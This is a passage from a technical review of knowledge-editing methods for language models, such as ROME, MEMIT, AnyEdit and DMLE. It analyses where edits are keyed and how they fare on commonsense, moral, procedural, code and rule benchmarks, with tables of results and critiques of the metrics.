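Edits at all three positions did better than further fine-tuning, even though the researchers gave fine-tuning an unfair advantage by using the test score to choose its stopping point. When they fixed the number of training rounds in advance, as a user would have to, fine-tuning corrected most of the errors but also reversed over half of the correct answers. Its F1 score fell to 56.89 on PEP3k and 48.02 on 20Q.

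Editing at the verb worked best on PEP3k, by more than five points, and worst on 20Q, by more than seven. In the smaller GPT-2 Large, the best positions were again the verb on PEP3k (89.08) and the object on 20Q (84.61), so the difference is unlikely to be specific to one model. On PEP3k, the verb edits in GPT-2 XL corrected 318 of the 360 errors and spoiled 82 right answers, while the subject edits corrected 278 and spoiled 152.

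Gupta and colleagues do not establish why the best position varies. The verbs in 20Q may carry less information, as "make" does in "Furnishings make noise". The learning rate may also matter. In both models, the rate chosen for verb edits on 20Q was lower than for the other two positions, by a factor of almost seven or more in GPT-2 Large. At a lower rate, the search may have ended before it reached a good value, although the researchers chose these rates because they did best on the validation set.

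On the validation sets, MEMIT-CSK beat ordinary MEMIT in GPT-2 XL by 95.09 to 90.51 on PEP3k and by 92.31 to 90.32 on 20Q. The PEP3k gain came with a move to the verb, but the winning 20Q edit was still at the subject and differed only in its layers (2–6 instead of 1–3) and other settings. The 20Q gain is therefore no evidence for moving the key to another word. It was also small, at about ten more correct answers out of 507. The 20Q test set provides better evidence for moving the key, because the object edit beat the subject edit there by 1.6 points. Someone choosing a position from the validation scores would still have picked the subject.

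### Synonyms lose the edit

An edit that teaches the model that soil absorbs oil should also make it accept "Dirt absorbs oil", "Soil consumes oil" and "Soil absorbs grease". Gupta and colleagues tested this by having GPT-3 replace one word at a time with a synonym. They started from statements that both GPT-2 models had judged wrongly, so the unedited scores are low. The table shows how often GPT-2 XL gave the right judgement, in per cent:

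| Dataset and edit | New subject word | New verb | New object word |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEP3k, no edit | 21.01 | 23.45 | 23.30 |
| PEP3k, subject edit | 27.75 | 56.83 | 58.67 |
| PEP3k, verb edit | 57.36 | 34.47 | 71.05 |
| PEP3k, object edit | 57.52 | 54.35 | 27.86 |
| 20Q, no edit | 33.02 | 24.78 | 29.38 |
| 20Q, subject edit | 34.48 | 57.47 | 58.82 |
| 20Q, verb edit | 37.44 | 29.80 | 47.25 |
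| 20Q, object edit | 61.90 | 60.37 | 33.76 |

For every edit in the table, the lowest score is for a synonym of the edited word. On PEP3k, the subject edit raised the score by less than 7 points for new subject words, but by 33 points for new verbs and 35 for new objects. GPT-2 Large showed the same pattern for all three positions on both datasets.

Key overlap predicts this result and much of the detail. The verb and object come after "soil", so replacing either one leaves the key for an edit at "soil" unchanged, and the scores for the two changes are nearly equal. An edit at "absorbs" uses a key computed from "Soil absorbs". A new object leaves that key unchanged, a new subject alters its context, and a new verb replaces the token itself. The scores fall in that order, from 71.05 to 57.36 to 34.47. The last object token comes after all the other words, so any replacement changes its key,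 but replacing the object changes it most.

An edit can fail when the statement is changed, even if the key stays the same. The subject edit corrected 72.08% of the original PEP3k statements but only 56.83% of those with a new verb. The judgement also depends on the words after the subject, and the edited value was fitted to one particular combination of them.

Porada and colleagues give another reason to expect failures with synonyms. They found that a different model, RoBERTa, was inconsistent about related words even without editing. It rated a person breathing as plausible but a dentist breathing as implausible, and "A chef knits clothing" as very plausible but "A worker knits a shirt" as implausible. GPT-2 may well have the same weakness, which would lower all the scores in the table but would not explain why the lowest score moves whenever the edit moves.

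The same keys also cause unwanted changes. After a subject edit on PEP3k, GPT-2 XL's judgement stayed the same for 81.21% of statements with a different subject, such as "Rocks absorb oil", but for only 64.15% of statements with the same subject and a different object, such as "Soil absorbs fire". On 20Q the figures were 87.22% and 71.00%. The judgement of "Soil absorbs grease" should change and that of "Soil absorbs fire" shouldn't, but both statements have the edited key at "soil", so the edit has the same effect on both at that position and only later processing can separate them.

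Gupta and colleagues traced the model again after the verb edits. Restoring the last verb token had an effect of 0.468, compared with 0.200 in the model with extra fine-tuning. They take this to confirm the link between where a judgement is located and where an edit works. But the edit had written a new answer at the verb, so the verb would matter more wherever the original judgement came from.

The edits had little effect on how often the model accepted the reasons behind a judgement, such as "Soil is porous, so it can absorb oil" for "Soil absorbs oil". On PEP3k, GPT-2 XL accepted 31.13% of such reasons both before editing and after the verb edits, and 35.85% after the subject edits.

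### Adding more keys

If a synonym has a different key, an editor can write the synonym into the model too. *ConKE* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does this on a large scale. For each commonsense item that a model gets wrong, GPT-4o writes more abstract versions and then new examples of them. The researchers edited the resulting items, about 160,000 in all, into four models with six to eight billion parameters. They tried ROME, MEMIT and GRACE, which keeps its edits in a separate lookup table.

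The edited models completed descriptions of events more plausibly than the unedited ones, and MEMIT did better with the extra items. But the scoring was generous, because an automatic judge called VERA both found the errors to correct and scored the corrected models, and the two human experts rated only outputs that VERA had already accepted. Zhang and colleagues also didn't compare the edits with ordinary fine-tuning on the same 160,000 items, so the benefit may have come from the extra data rather than from editing.

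Expanding an item automatically can also introduce mistakes, because what is plausible for a category isn't reliably plausible for its members, or vice versa. Porada and colleagues point out that a person can give birth but a man can't, and that a baby fits inside a shoebox but a person in general doesn't. An editor therefore can't just extend a statement about people to every kind of person.

Some commonsense knowledge has an obvious subject, and ROME seems to work better on it. In *CaseEdit*, Reddy and Kuo (2025) edited facts about household objects, such as making a butter knife a tool for tightening screws. "Butter knife" can be used as the key, just as "Space Needle" can. After 50 sequential edits to a small Llama model, ROME scored 0.88 on multiple-choice questions about the edited facts, MEMIT 0.90 and AlphaEdit 0.93.

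These scores are hard to compare with others because of the details of the test. The unedited model scored 0.00 on every measure, including locality, which uses questions about other objects such as a chef's knife. An unedited model should get many of those right, so the scores can't be ordinary accuracies. One of the generalisation questions, "What can I use to tighten a screw?", doesn't mention the butter knife. ROME scored 0.84 on generalisation, although its edits normally work in only one direction. The answer options may have named the butter knife.

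### Events and their consequences

Much everyday knowledge concerns what people want, feel or do after an event. *Commonsense Knowledge Editing Based on Free-Text in LLMs* (2024) presents CKEBench, a set of 15,600 such items from ATOMIC, a database of everyday causes and effects. One prompt is "PersonX about to get married, as a result, PersonX wants to", with the answer "live happily ever after". Answers average 16 tokens, which may be more than a single value vector can reliably produce.

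The researchers treat everything before the relation as the subject, so the subject of that item is the whole clause about PersonX getting married. "PersonX" stands for anyone, and thousands of other items begin with it, so it doesn't identify the item the way "Space Needle" does. The last token of the clause doesn't identify it either, because many different events can end in "married" and the same event can be worded to end in something else.

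The study claims that models store this knowledge less locally than encyclopedic facts, across many MLP and attention layers. Its main evidence is a version of causal tracing. Because the answers are whole phrases, the researchers had the model generate text after restoring a vector, then averaged GPT-4's and Llama-3's ratings of how similar the text was to the expected answer, instead of measuring that answer's probability.

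A similarity rating is a much less direct measure. Many sensible continuations could follow news of a wedding, and a judge may give partial credit to any of them, whichever layer the researchers restored. A scattered pattern could therefore mean that the knowledge is scattered or that the ratings are noisy. The study replaced PersonX with various names and kept only the locations that appeared with every name. This should remove effects of particular names, but it doesn't solve the problem with the ratings.

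A second test measured the similarity between the vectors entering and leaving each layer, assuming that layers that change the vector most contribute most to the answer. But a layer can change a vector for many reasons unrelated to the fact. The paper also interprets the test inconsistently, taking a similarity near zero in one place as a sign that a layer matters most and in another as a sign that the layer isn't very helpful.

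The editing method, DEM (Dynamics-aware Editing Method), uses the same idea to choose where to edit. For each prompt it picks the three layers that change the last token's vector most, and then updates both the MLP and the attention weights there with MEMIT's formula. GPT-4 scored the outputs by their similarity to the expected text. The results for GPT-J were:

| Method | Edited prompt | Rewordings | Specificity | Other names for PersonX |
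|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 14.5 | 12.1 | 9.4 | 7.2 |
| MEMIT | 45.6 | 21.8 | 35.6 | 21.8 |
| PMET | 56.8 | 53.3 | 48.8 | 27.9 |
| DEM | 60.3 | 57.4 | 50.3 | 41.7 |

The last column, which the paper calls "Commonsense", tests whether an edit still works when a name replaces PersonX. The end of the clause stays the same in these prompts, so the key's token doesn't change, but its context does. MEMIT scored less than half as high on these prompts as on the edited ones. DEM's score fell less, and its lead over PMET was 13.8 points here, compared with 3.5 on the edited prompts. In Llama-2-7B, DEM scored 62.2 on the edited prompts and 43.4 with other names.

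The specificity column can't be measuring whether an edit leaves a model's other answers intact, as specificity usually does, because the unedited model, whose answers are all intact, has the lowest score. In the paper's sample record, the neighbouring prompts seem to have the same expected answer as the edit. If that is typical, a model could score well by giving its new answer to other questions too.

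Experiments that removed parts of DEM give little support to the claim about attention layers. Removing the attention edits lowered the score on edited prompts by 1.8 points, from 60.3 to 58.5, while removing the MLP edits lowered it by 41.5 points, to 18.8, not far above the unedited model. An editor therefore gains little by changing the attention layers, though given Hase and colleagues' results, this doesn't prove that those layers hold none of the knowledge. Choosing the layers separately for each prompt helped more, adding 10.2 points to the score with other names.

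### Redefining a concept

A category such as "publisher" provides a clear word for the key, but changing the category's meaning should affect all its members. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models* with ConceptEdit, a benchmark of 452 concepts with 8,767 members in total. An edit gives one concept the definition of another, such as redefining "military person" as someone who rides in horse races.

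ROME and MEMIT had little trouble with the definitions themselves. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, ROME scored 92.46% on the edited prompt and MEMIT 91.18%. Wang and colleagues then asked about particular members. If "publisher" has a new meaning, the model should no longer classify Victoria University Press as one. They counted the members that left the category and subtracted any that joined it. These are the results as a percentage of concepts, for new definitions from the same broad area:

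| Model | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning | Definition in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 23.0 | 3.3 | 17.7 | 4.4 |
| GPT-J | 14.2 | 13.1 | 19.3 | −18.1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 32.7 | 30.8 | 0.7 | 3.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 10.6 | 16.8 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

Even the best result is only about a third. GPT-J's score was negative because it wrongly rejected some members before the edit and accepted them afterwards. Fine-tuning scored 100% on the edited definitions in Llama and Mistral but left the classification of nearly all members unchanged, so a model can evidently learn to repeat a definition without applying it.

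Any effect the ROME edits had on the test question doesn't show that the change passed from the concept to its members, because the question, "Whether Victoria University Press belongs to category publisher?", names the concept. When the model processes "publisher", it produces a key close to the edited one and retrieves the new value. A question about what Victoria University Press does would be a harder test, because the edit never changed the value stored under the name of the press. ROME should have much less effect on the answer.

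The score also counts any departure from the category as a success, including one caused by damage to the concept. An edit that made the model's output about publishers unreliable would produce some correct "no" answers. Asking whether a well-known jockey now counts as a "military person" would help to rule this out, since there is no reason to expect a damaged model to start answering "yes".

Wang and colleagues use causal tracing in Llama to offer another explanation for the limited reach. For the question that names both the press and the category, they found strong effects in the attention modules of about the first ten layers. They suggest that attention connects members to concepts in these layers, so an edit to the MLPs might change the definition without changing the connection. Their main example is a single concept, "publisher". The explanation is reasonable, but the reach would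 also be limited because the members' own keys are not edited.

### Moral judgements about actions

Moral judgements offer a cleaner test of the key, because the action usually comes first and the judgement last. The benchmark *CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) contains edits such as changing "accountability" to "self-incrimination" in "Confessing to a mistake demonstrates accountability". GPT-4 wrote the examples, which cover 300 actions for each of four ethical theories. ROME takes its key from the last token of the action phrase, here the end of "mistake".

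Ripa and Davies then reworded either the action or the verb phrase. For cheating on an exam, a new action phrase might be "committing academic dishonesty", while a new verb phrase changes "demonstrates" to "exemplifies". The results for GPT-2 XL, in per cent, were:

| Method | Edited prompt | Reworded action | Reworded verb phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 63 | 16 | 18 |
| ROME | 100 | 27 | 79 |
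| SERAC | 100 | 75 | 73 |
| IKE | 100 | 81 | 57 |
| LoRA | 100 | 86 | 93 |

SERAC keeps edits in an external memory and uses a classifier to determine when they apply. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small additional matrices.

ROME's edits survived most rewordings of the verb phrase but few rewordings of the action, because ROME takes its key from the action and the verb phrase comes after it. Ripa and Davies give the same explanation. The reworded actions weren't simply harder to recognise, since IKE, which puts the new judgement in the prompt, did much better on them than on reworded verb phrases. When MEMIT made 300 edits at once, its results were similar to ROME's, averaging 26% on reworded actions and 80% on reworded verb phrases.

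ROME did somewhat better in a larger model. On a smaller set of 30 broad actions per theory, it scored 47% on reworded actions in Llama-2-7B, compared with 30% in GPT-2 XL. Its scores on reworded verb phrases were about the same in both models, at 81% and 83%. Different descriptions of an action may have more similar keys in Llama.

Another risk of using the end of an action phrase as the key is that an edit to one action may affect its opposite, since opposite actions often end with the same words, as in "keeping a promise" and "breaking a promise". The benchmark's neighbouring prompts don't test this, because they describe other actions that deserve the same judgement the edited action had before the edit. An edit about stealing, for example, comes with prompts about fraud and tax evasion.

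Even for those neighbours, the measure of side effects is not very sensitive. Ripa and Davies recorded how much the probabilities of particular words shifted, and found average changes of 0.0027 or less for every method. A specific word such as "accountability" usually starts with a low probability because many other words would fit. Its probability therefore can't fall far, and a small absolute change could still be relatively large.

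Ripa and Davies suggest that LoRA's success may mean that moral reasoning is spread more widely through the model than facts are. A simpler possibility is that LoRA doesn't tie the new judgement to one token's key, so a different description of the action can still trigger it. ROME has trouble with alternative descriptions even outside moral reasoning, as when "La Pulga" is used for Lionel Messi.

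It is also unclear how many moral judgements the edits changed. Ripa and Davies compared the probabilities of the original and new judgements before editing. The original was clearly more probable for the utilitarian examples and slightly more probable for those based on moral rules. For care ethics and virtue ethics the difference was close to zero, so GPT-2 XL did not really favour the conventional judgement. In those cases, ROME's perfect score on the edited prompts shows that it can make the model produce a chosen word after a phrase, which is easier than reversing a moral judgement.

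## Procedures, rules and other long answers

The answer to a question such as "How do I divide 952 by 7 on paper?" is a procedure, which is hard to change with ROME for two reasons. No word in the question names long division, so there is no subject to supply the key. The answer also has many steps in a fixed order, and one value would have to produce them all.

A question can need a long answer without lacking a named subject, and the reverse is also possible. "What were Charles Strachey's main contributions to British politics and law?" names its subject but needs a paragraph-long answer. "What should I take with me if it rains?" needs only a one-word answer but isn't about any named thing.

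### Taking the key from the end of the question

An editor who can't find a subject can take the key from the last token of the question, by which point the model has processed the whole question. *Everything is Editable* (Deng, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested this on KEBench, a set of questions built from fact triples. These questions do have subjects, so the two positions can be compared directly. The table shows accuracy in per cent for both positions and for UnKE, the paper's own method.

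| Method and position of the key | Original question | Reworded question |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, last subject token | 77.90 | 68.40 |
| ROME, end of the question | 44.10 | 23.60 |
| MEMIT, last subject token | 74.80 | 64.30 |
| MEMIT, end of the question | 37.60 | 27.10 |
| UnKE, end of the question | 94.30 | 86.40 |

Rewording the question lowers ROME's score more when the key is at the end, where it depends on the whole question. ROME's score on reworded questions was 88% of its score on the original ones with the key at the subject, and 54% with the key at the end.

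The drop on the original questions is harder to explain. ROME's formula makes the matrix return the chosen value for the chosen key, wherever that key comes from. So either the search found a poor value, or the key in the test question differed from the averaged key ROME used. Unsuitable settings could cause either problem. Meng and colleagues chose ROME's layer and search settings for subject tokens, and Deng and colleagues report using default settings for the methods they compared. RETS edits a much later layer, using a key that usually comes from the end of the prompt, and it succeeded on every edited prompt in GPT-2 XL.

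UnKE is better evidence that an edit doesn't need a subject. It searches for a vector at the end of the question that makes the model produce the new answer. It then trains all the weights of one layer, including the attention weights, until the layer produces that vector itself. Two other loss terms keep the layer's output the same for a sample of other texts and for the earlier tokens of the question.

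This is a much larger intervention than a rank-one edit, and it does somewhat more damage. On questions about unrelated facts, UnKE scored 90.40% for the edited subject and 68.80% for the object, compared with 96.80% and 76.80% for ROME. The results therefore show that ROME and MEMIT, as their developers tuned them, depend on a subject, but not that every edit does. Nobody seems to have repeated the KEBench test with ROME's layer and search retuned for the end of the question.

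Better tuning wouldn't remove the dependence on wording, and that dependence is a bigger problem for procedures than for facts. Someone who wants help with long division may ask about 952 and 7 or about 84 and 6, and each question produces a different key.

### One value for a whole paragraph

Deng and colleagues also built UnKEBench, a set of 1,000 texts that contradict what models have learned, each with a question that the text answers. The text about Strachey describes him as a Liberal member of parliament for Nottingham from 1868 to 1874. After a ROME edit, the model's output instead gave him a key role in passing the Reform Act of 1832. The output matched the text's general theme of politics and reform but contained almost none of its details.

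Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AnyEdit*, attribute such failures to an "efficacy barrier". They argue that changing the vector at one token can shift the model's output only by a limited amount, while a long derivation or program usually starts with a very low probability and so needs a large shift. The effect of the change also fades as the model generates more text. In their tests, MEMIT and AlphaEdit did much worse once the answer exceeded 30 tokens.

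Their formal statement of the barrier adds little to this. They state that an edit succeeds only if the best available change makes the intended answer more probable than every other answer, which is close to a definition of success and doesn't involve the answer's length.

Long answers would fail more often even if the effect of the edit didn't fade. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If an edit gives every token a probability of 0.98, the model produces a 30-token answer exactly with a probability of 0.55, and a 100-token answer with a probability of 0.13. This also makes one of Jiang and colleagues' experiments harder to interpret, in which disturbing the question changed the probability of long answers less than that of short ones. If they measured the absolute change in the probability of the whole answer, it had to be small for long answers,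 because that probability was already tiny.

UnKE's results show that the capacity of one vector doesn't fully explain the limit. Like MEMIT, UnKE searches for a single vector at the end of the question, but in Llama-3-8B-Instruct it reproduced the UnKEBench texts with a ROUGE-L score of 93.33, compared with 30.49 for MEMIT. (ROUGE-L measures how much of the reference text appears in the output in the same order.) The two methods differ mainly in how they write the change into the weights. MEMIT's least-squares update may not reproduce the intended vector accurately enough for a long text, which can go wrong at any token. Jiang and colleagues found that UnKE also deteriorated on longer answers.

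### Editing an answer in chunks

Jiang and colleagues' repair, AnyEdit, divides the answer into chunks, usually of 40 or 50 tokens. The first key comes from the end of the question, and its value should make the model produce the first chunk. The second key comes from the last token of the first chunk, and so on. AnyEdit then uses MEMIT's formula to write all the key-value pairs into the weights. The longest answer in their tests has 458 tokens, so it needs 12 keys, one for each chunk of up to 40 tokens.

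None of these keys needs a subject. The method also works with existing editors, adding about a quarter to the editing time on average. These are the ROUGE-L scores on UnKEBench for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Method | Original question | Reworded question | Questions about details |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 23.67 | 23.52 | – |
| MEMIT | 30.49 | 28.65 | 22.56 |
| MEMIT in chunks | 92.96 | 85.91 | 41.67 |
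| AlphaEdit | 26.59 | 25.92 | 20.71 |
| AlphaEdit in chunks | 80.92 | 72.22 | 40.56 |
| UnKE | 93.33 | 78.42 | 37.87 |
| UnKE in chunks | 99.68 | 85.75 | 41.45 |

MEMIT alone scored little better than no edit, and chunking more than tripled its score. With chunking, MEMIT takes its first key from the end of the question, so this result is further evidence that it can work without a subject.

However, the model has to produce the chunks in order. The key for the third chunk occurs only after the model has produced the first two, so an early mistake can prevent the rest of the edit from taking effect. If the model gets each chunk right with a probability of 0.95, it will get all 12 right about 54% of the time. Rewording the question can also cause a mistake at the start. On another benchmark, AKEW, MEMIT in chunks scored 95.87 on the original questions but 46.00 on reworded ones.

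Questions about details expose the same weakness. One UnKEBench text explains colour vision, and one detail question about it is what the cells at the back of the eye are called. The model doesn't go through the earlier chunks to answer such a question, so it may never produce the key for the chunk with the answer. Deng and colleagues found a similar gap in Llama-2-7B-Chat edited with UnKE, which could recite the texts almost perfectly but scored 42.49% on detail questions. An unedited model with the text in its prompt scored 94.60%, so the questions were not too hard.

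To test other formats, Jiang and colleagues assembled EditEverything, a collection of mathematics, code, chemistry, news and poetry. They report that AnyEdit raised ROUGE-L by 60.58% on code and 52.38% on news, its largest gains.

Such scores can reward a wrong answer, as in one of their mathematical examples. The problem is to find log_y(x⁴) given that log_x(y³) = 2. Since y³ = x², x = y^(3/2), so x⁴ = y⁶ and the answer is 6. The target text mistakenly treats log_y(x⁴) as the reciprocal of log_x(y⁴) and arrives at 3/8. After editing with MEMIT or AlphaEdit, Qwen2.5-7B answered 6. After editing with AnyEdit, it reproduced the faulty derivation and answered 3/8, which the benchmark counts as success.

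AnyEdit therefore worked as intended, but it isn't clear that the model learned a new method. Testing that would require a related question, such as log_y(x²), for which the correct answer is 3 and the faulty method gives 3/4. A model that still answered 3 would have memorised one text without changing how it handles logarithms. EditEverything compares answers with the target text and doesn't test whether a new method carries over to other problems.

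### How many keys does a long answer need?

AnyEdit performed worse when chunks were too long and took more time when they were shorter, so Jiang and colleagues recommend chunks of about 40 tokens. Later work suggests that the right number of keys also depends on what each value has to do and where the keys are.

Su, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *μKE*, point out that AnyEdit fits each value to the next chunk only, although the change at one token affects everything the model generates afterwards. Their method fits the first value to the first chunk, then to the first two, then to the first three, and so on. If these fits are weighted equally, the first chunk of a three-chunk answer counts three times, the second twice and the third once. The method adjusts these weights for each answer.

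In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this raised BLEU, which measures matches between short word sequences, from 77.91 to 90.24 on the original UnKEBench questions. ROUGE-L rose by only 1.4 points, and on reworded questions it fell by 2.9. μKE used chunks of 30 tokens and AnyEdit used 40, so some of the gain may have come from the extra keys. Su and colleagues also compared the methods with equal chunks of 20 tokens, and μKE's scores depended less on the length of the answer. Finding the values in order worked better than searching for them all at once.

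Su and colleagues found that AnyEdit's ROUGE-L score was noticeably lower on poetry than on the other formats in both models they tested, while μKE's remained steady. AnyEdit computes its first value without accounting for later lines, which may matter more in a poem because each line is harder to predict from the one before.

The keys' positions matter as well as their number. *ManiEdit* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ends chunks at tokens with unusual keys, as measured by kᵀΣ⁻¹k, where Σ is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text. Apart from scale, this is the quantity a in MEMIT's update, so a higher value brings the output closer to its target. Using AnyEdit's evenly spaced positions instead lowered ROUGE-L on reworded questions by 4.62 points on average.

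ManiEdit is mainly meant to make many long edits in succession, which AnyEdit does badly. After 500 UnKEBench edits to Qwen2.5-7B, ManiEdit scored 39.43 on the original questions and AnyEdit scored 15.94. AnyEdit scored 94.89 when Jiang and colleagues edited one text at a time. If each answer has four chunks, 500 edits write 2,000 key-value pairs into the same few matrices. But the extra keys can't fully explain AnyEdit's low score, because ordinary MEMIT scored only 16.89 in the same test.

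### Changing a fact that a procedure uses

Many practical instructions depend on ordinary facts, as directions to the Eiffel Tower depend on which city it is in. In *ScEdit*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested whether editing such a fact in a model also changes the step-by-step instructions it generates.

In one example, the edit moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. GPT-4 was asked how a Chinese traveller can get there, and it answered in nine short steps based on the old location. Li and colleagues cut the answer off just before its first mention of Paris, so that it ended with "Buy a flight ticket to". They then gave the edited model the question and the unfinished steps, and checked whether it gave Rome a higher probability than Paris. To measure side effects, they did the same with instructions for visiting the Louvre, where Paris should still have the higher probability.

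The benchmark has 1,830 false edits adapted from CounterFact, with 7,342 sets of unfinished steps. For this part, Li and colleagues also had the edited Llama-3-8B write complete instructions. GPT-4 rated these from 1 to 7 on four criteria, including whether they agreed with the new fact. The other results in the table are in per cent:

| Method | Edited fact | Steps using the fact | Steps about other subjects | Agreement with the new fact |
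|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 7.32 | 9.19 | 92.53 | 2.48 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.00 | 98.82 | 8.37 | 2.97 |
| ROME | 99.95 | 90.24 | 75.71 | 4.32 |
| MEMIT | 98.63 | 58.86 | 92.13 | 3.67 |
| New fact in the prompt | 92.30 | 77.02 | 56.48 | 4.35 |

ROME had the best balance between changing the steps and preserving other subjects. Its success is unsurprising because the question names the Eiffel Tower and so produces the edited key. MEMIT preserved other subjects better but changed far fewer of the steps, which is consistent with its softer constraint. Fine-tuning made the new object more probable almost everywhere, including in instructions about the Louvre.

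In GPT-J, MEND succeeded on 97.32% of the facts but only 23.40% of the steps, compared with 86.50% of the steps for ROME and 74.59% for MEMIT. Li and colleagues also tested 1,762 real changes recorded between 2021 and 2023. For these changes in GPT-J, ROME's success rate on the steps was 74.29% and MEMIT's was 64.66%, while putting the new fact in the prompt reached 85.07%.

The edits looked less successful in the complete instructions than in the probabilities. Under GPT-4's guidelines, instructions that mentioned neither the old object nor the new one got 3 points for agreement, so MEMIT's 3.67 is only slightly above that baseline. ROME's 4.32 is also well short of 7. In one case, ROME changed the native language of the mathematician Thomas Joannes Stieltjes from Dutch to English. The edit did well on the probability tests, but the model's instructions introduced Arabic. Across the benchmark,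 success on the unfinished steps correlated only weakly (0.17) with the agreement rating.

All these edits change a fact that a procedure uses. The steps for visiting the Eiffel Tower, which are to find a flight, buy a ticket, book a hotel and go, stay much the same, and only the destination changes. A new requirement to book a time slot before buying the flight would add a step and change the order, which replacing "Paris" with another word would not do.

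Some facts do change the steps of a procedure. Li and colleagues introduce their benchmark with the example of Singapore's decision to let Chinese tourists enter without a visa. An up-to-date answer should leave out the visa application, but a test that compares two words at a fixed point can't show whether it does. Only the ratings of complete instructions could show that.

### A changed programming interface

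Software has the same distinction. A new default colour is a fact that code can use, while a new way of calling a function changes the code itself.

Suppose an image library replaces `resize(image, width, height)` with `resize(image, size)`, where `size is a pair of numbers, so `resize(photo, 640, 480)` must become `resize(photo, (640, 480))`. An edit could use the function's name as the subject and take the key from its last token. But the value would have to make the model add brackets several tokens later, for any image and any dimensions. If the edited model has an independent 90% chance of writing each call correctly, it has only a 59% chance of getting every call right in a program with five.

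Other libraries may also have a function called resize. As with the two Michael Jordans, an edit meant for one could break correct calls to another, unless earlier text, such as the import statement, makes their keys different enough.

Scores based on text similarity would barely differ between the old interface and the new one. For example, if a correct program of 40 tokens calls resize once, the version with the old call lacks only two brackets. Its 38 tokens are all correct and in the right order, so it has 100% precision, 95% recall and a ROUGE-L score of 97.4%. A version of ROUGE-L that ignores punctuation would give it 100%, even though the program would stop with an error.

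AnyEdit's 60.58% gain on code is measured in ROUGE-L. The items come from MBPP, a set of about 1,000 short Python problems, and each edit teaches the model one solution to one problem. The result shows that editing in chunks helps a model reproduce a given program. Testing an edit that changes a function's interface would require running new programs that call the function.

### One rule in three forms

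Rules combine several of these problems. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuleEdit-200, a set of 200 rules from mathematics and introductory physics. Each rule comes as a formula, a description in words and a numerical instance, all altered in the same way, and an edit should change all three.

One of the rules is the law of refraction, which describes how light bends when it passes between materials. The real law is n₁ sin θ₁ = n₂ sin θ₂, where n is a material's refractive index and θ is the angle of the light. The altered version replaces multiplication with subtraction. The table shows what GPT-J produced after Wang and colleagues edited it with their own method.

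| Form | Answer under the altered rule | GPT-J after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | n₁ − sin θ₁ = n₂ − sin θ₂ | n − sin θ₁ = n − sin θ₂ = 0.5 |
| Description | The index minus the sine is equal for both materials | The same, in similar words |
| Instance: n₁ = 1.5, sin θ₁ = 0.5, n₂ = 1.2 | sin θ₂ = 0.2 | 0.2 |

The instance works out because 1.5 − 0.5 and 1.2 − 0.2 both equal 1.0. The real law would give 0.625. The formula isn't quite right because it has the same n on both sides, which would mean that light never bends. When the researchers phrased the request for the formula as a question, the model gave a different, incorrect equation.

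The three prompts show why one key can't reach the whole rule. The formula and description prompts both contain "law of refraction", so an edit can take its key from "refraction". The value stored there would have to lead to symbols in one case and a sentence in the other, much as John Smith's key had to serve both his sport and his country. The instance prompt mentions only the "angle of refraction", which ends in the same token but gives it a different context. Another exercise might describe a ray passing from glass into water without using the word "refraction", and the model would then have to apply the altered rule without producing the edited key.

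Even if the key were always the same, the instance would have no fixed answer to store. If n₂ changes from 1.2 to 1.3, the answer changes from 0.2 to 0.3. A value that only makes "0.2" more probable would be wrong, so the edit has to affect the calculation.

### Different layers for different forms

Wang and colleagues used causal tracing, with noise on the name of the rule, to look for the layers involved in each form. In all four models, the largest effects were at the last token of the name, but the layers differed:

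| Model | Formulas and descriptions | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2–4 | 13–15 |
| Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B | around 3–5 | around 12–14 |
| Llama-3-8B | 7–9 | 15–16 |

They conclude that models organise the forms of a rule in different layers. The consistency across models supports this to some extent, but the prompts also differ in other ways. An instance such as "The geometric mean of 3, 9, and 27 is" puts numbers after the name and requires a calculation, so the later layers may reflect the calculation. The researchers also rewrote the prompts so that each one contained the rule's name, which leaves out exercises that never mention it. The 1,000 prompts they report per form are 200 prompts repeated five times, so the repeats add no new rules. All 200 went into the trace, including any rules that a model couldn't apply.

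Distributed Multi-Layer Editing (DMLE) uses MEMIT's approach but makes two separate changes, one to the early layers for the formula and description together, and one to the middle layers for the instance.

Wang and colleagues don't score the gains for formulas and descriptions separately. They report how often the edited model applies the rule correctly to numerical instances, and how well it reflects the rule across all three forms, with another language model as the judge. In GPT-J, DMLE scored 59.19% on instances and 84.92% across the forms, compared with 23.08% and 11.25% for MEMIT. The next table includes versions of DMLE that the researchers tested to find out which parts of it matter, in per cent:

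| Method | Instances, Qwen2-7B | All forms, Qwen2-7B | Instances, Llama-3-8B | All forms, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 38.92 | 19.63 | 31.42 | 15.63 |
| MEMIT | 39.92 | 19.63 | 26.58 | 12.38 |
| New rule in the prompt | 50.58 | 29.13 | 38.58 | 28.00 |
| All three forms edited, same layers | 50.58 | 82.50 | 35.50 | 42.25 |
| All three forms edited, layers chosen by form | 63.92 | 84.88 | 40.42 | 44.25 |
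| DMLE | 64.58 | 87.63 | 41.21 | 45.88 |

The first three methods received only one form of the rule at a time, and their scores are averages over the three forms. DMLE received all three. In Qwen2-7B, editing all three forms in the same layers accounts for 62.87 points of DMLE's 68-point lead over MEMIT across the forms, so choosing layers by tracing can account for only a small part of it.

The test also favours a method that is trained on every form of the rule. In the paper's example of the geometric mean, the prompt that tests the description is the same one that the edit used. DMLE had therefore already learned the answer, while an editor that changed only the formula would have to generalise the rule to new wording.

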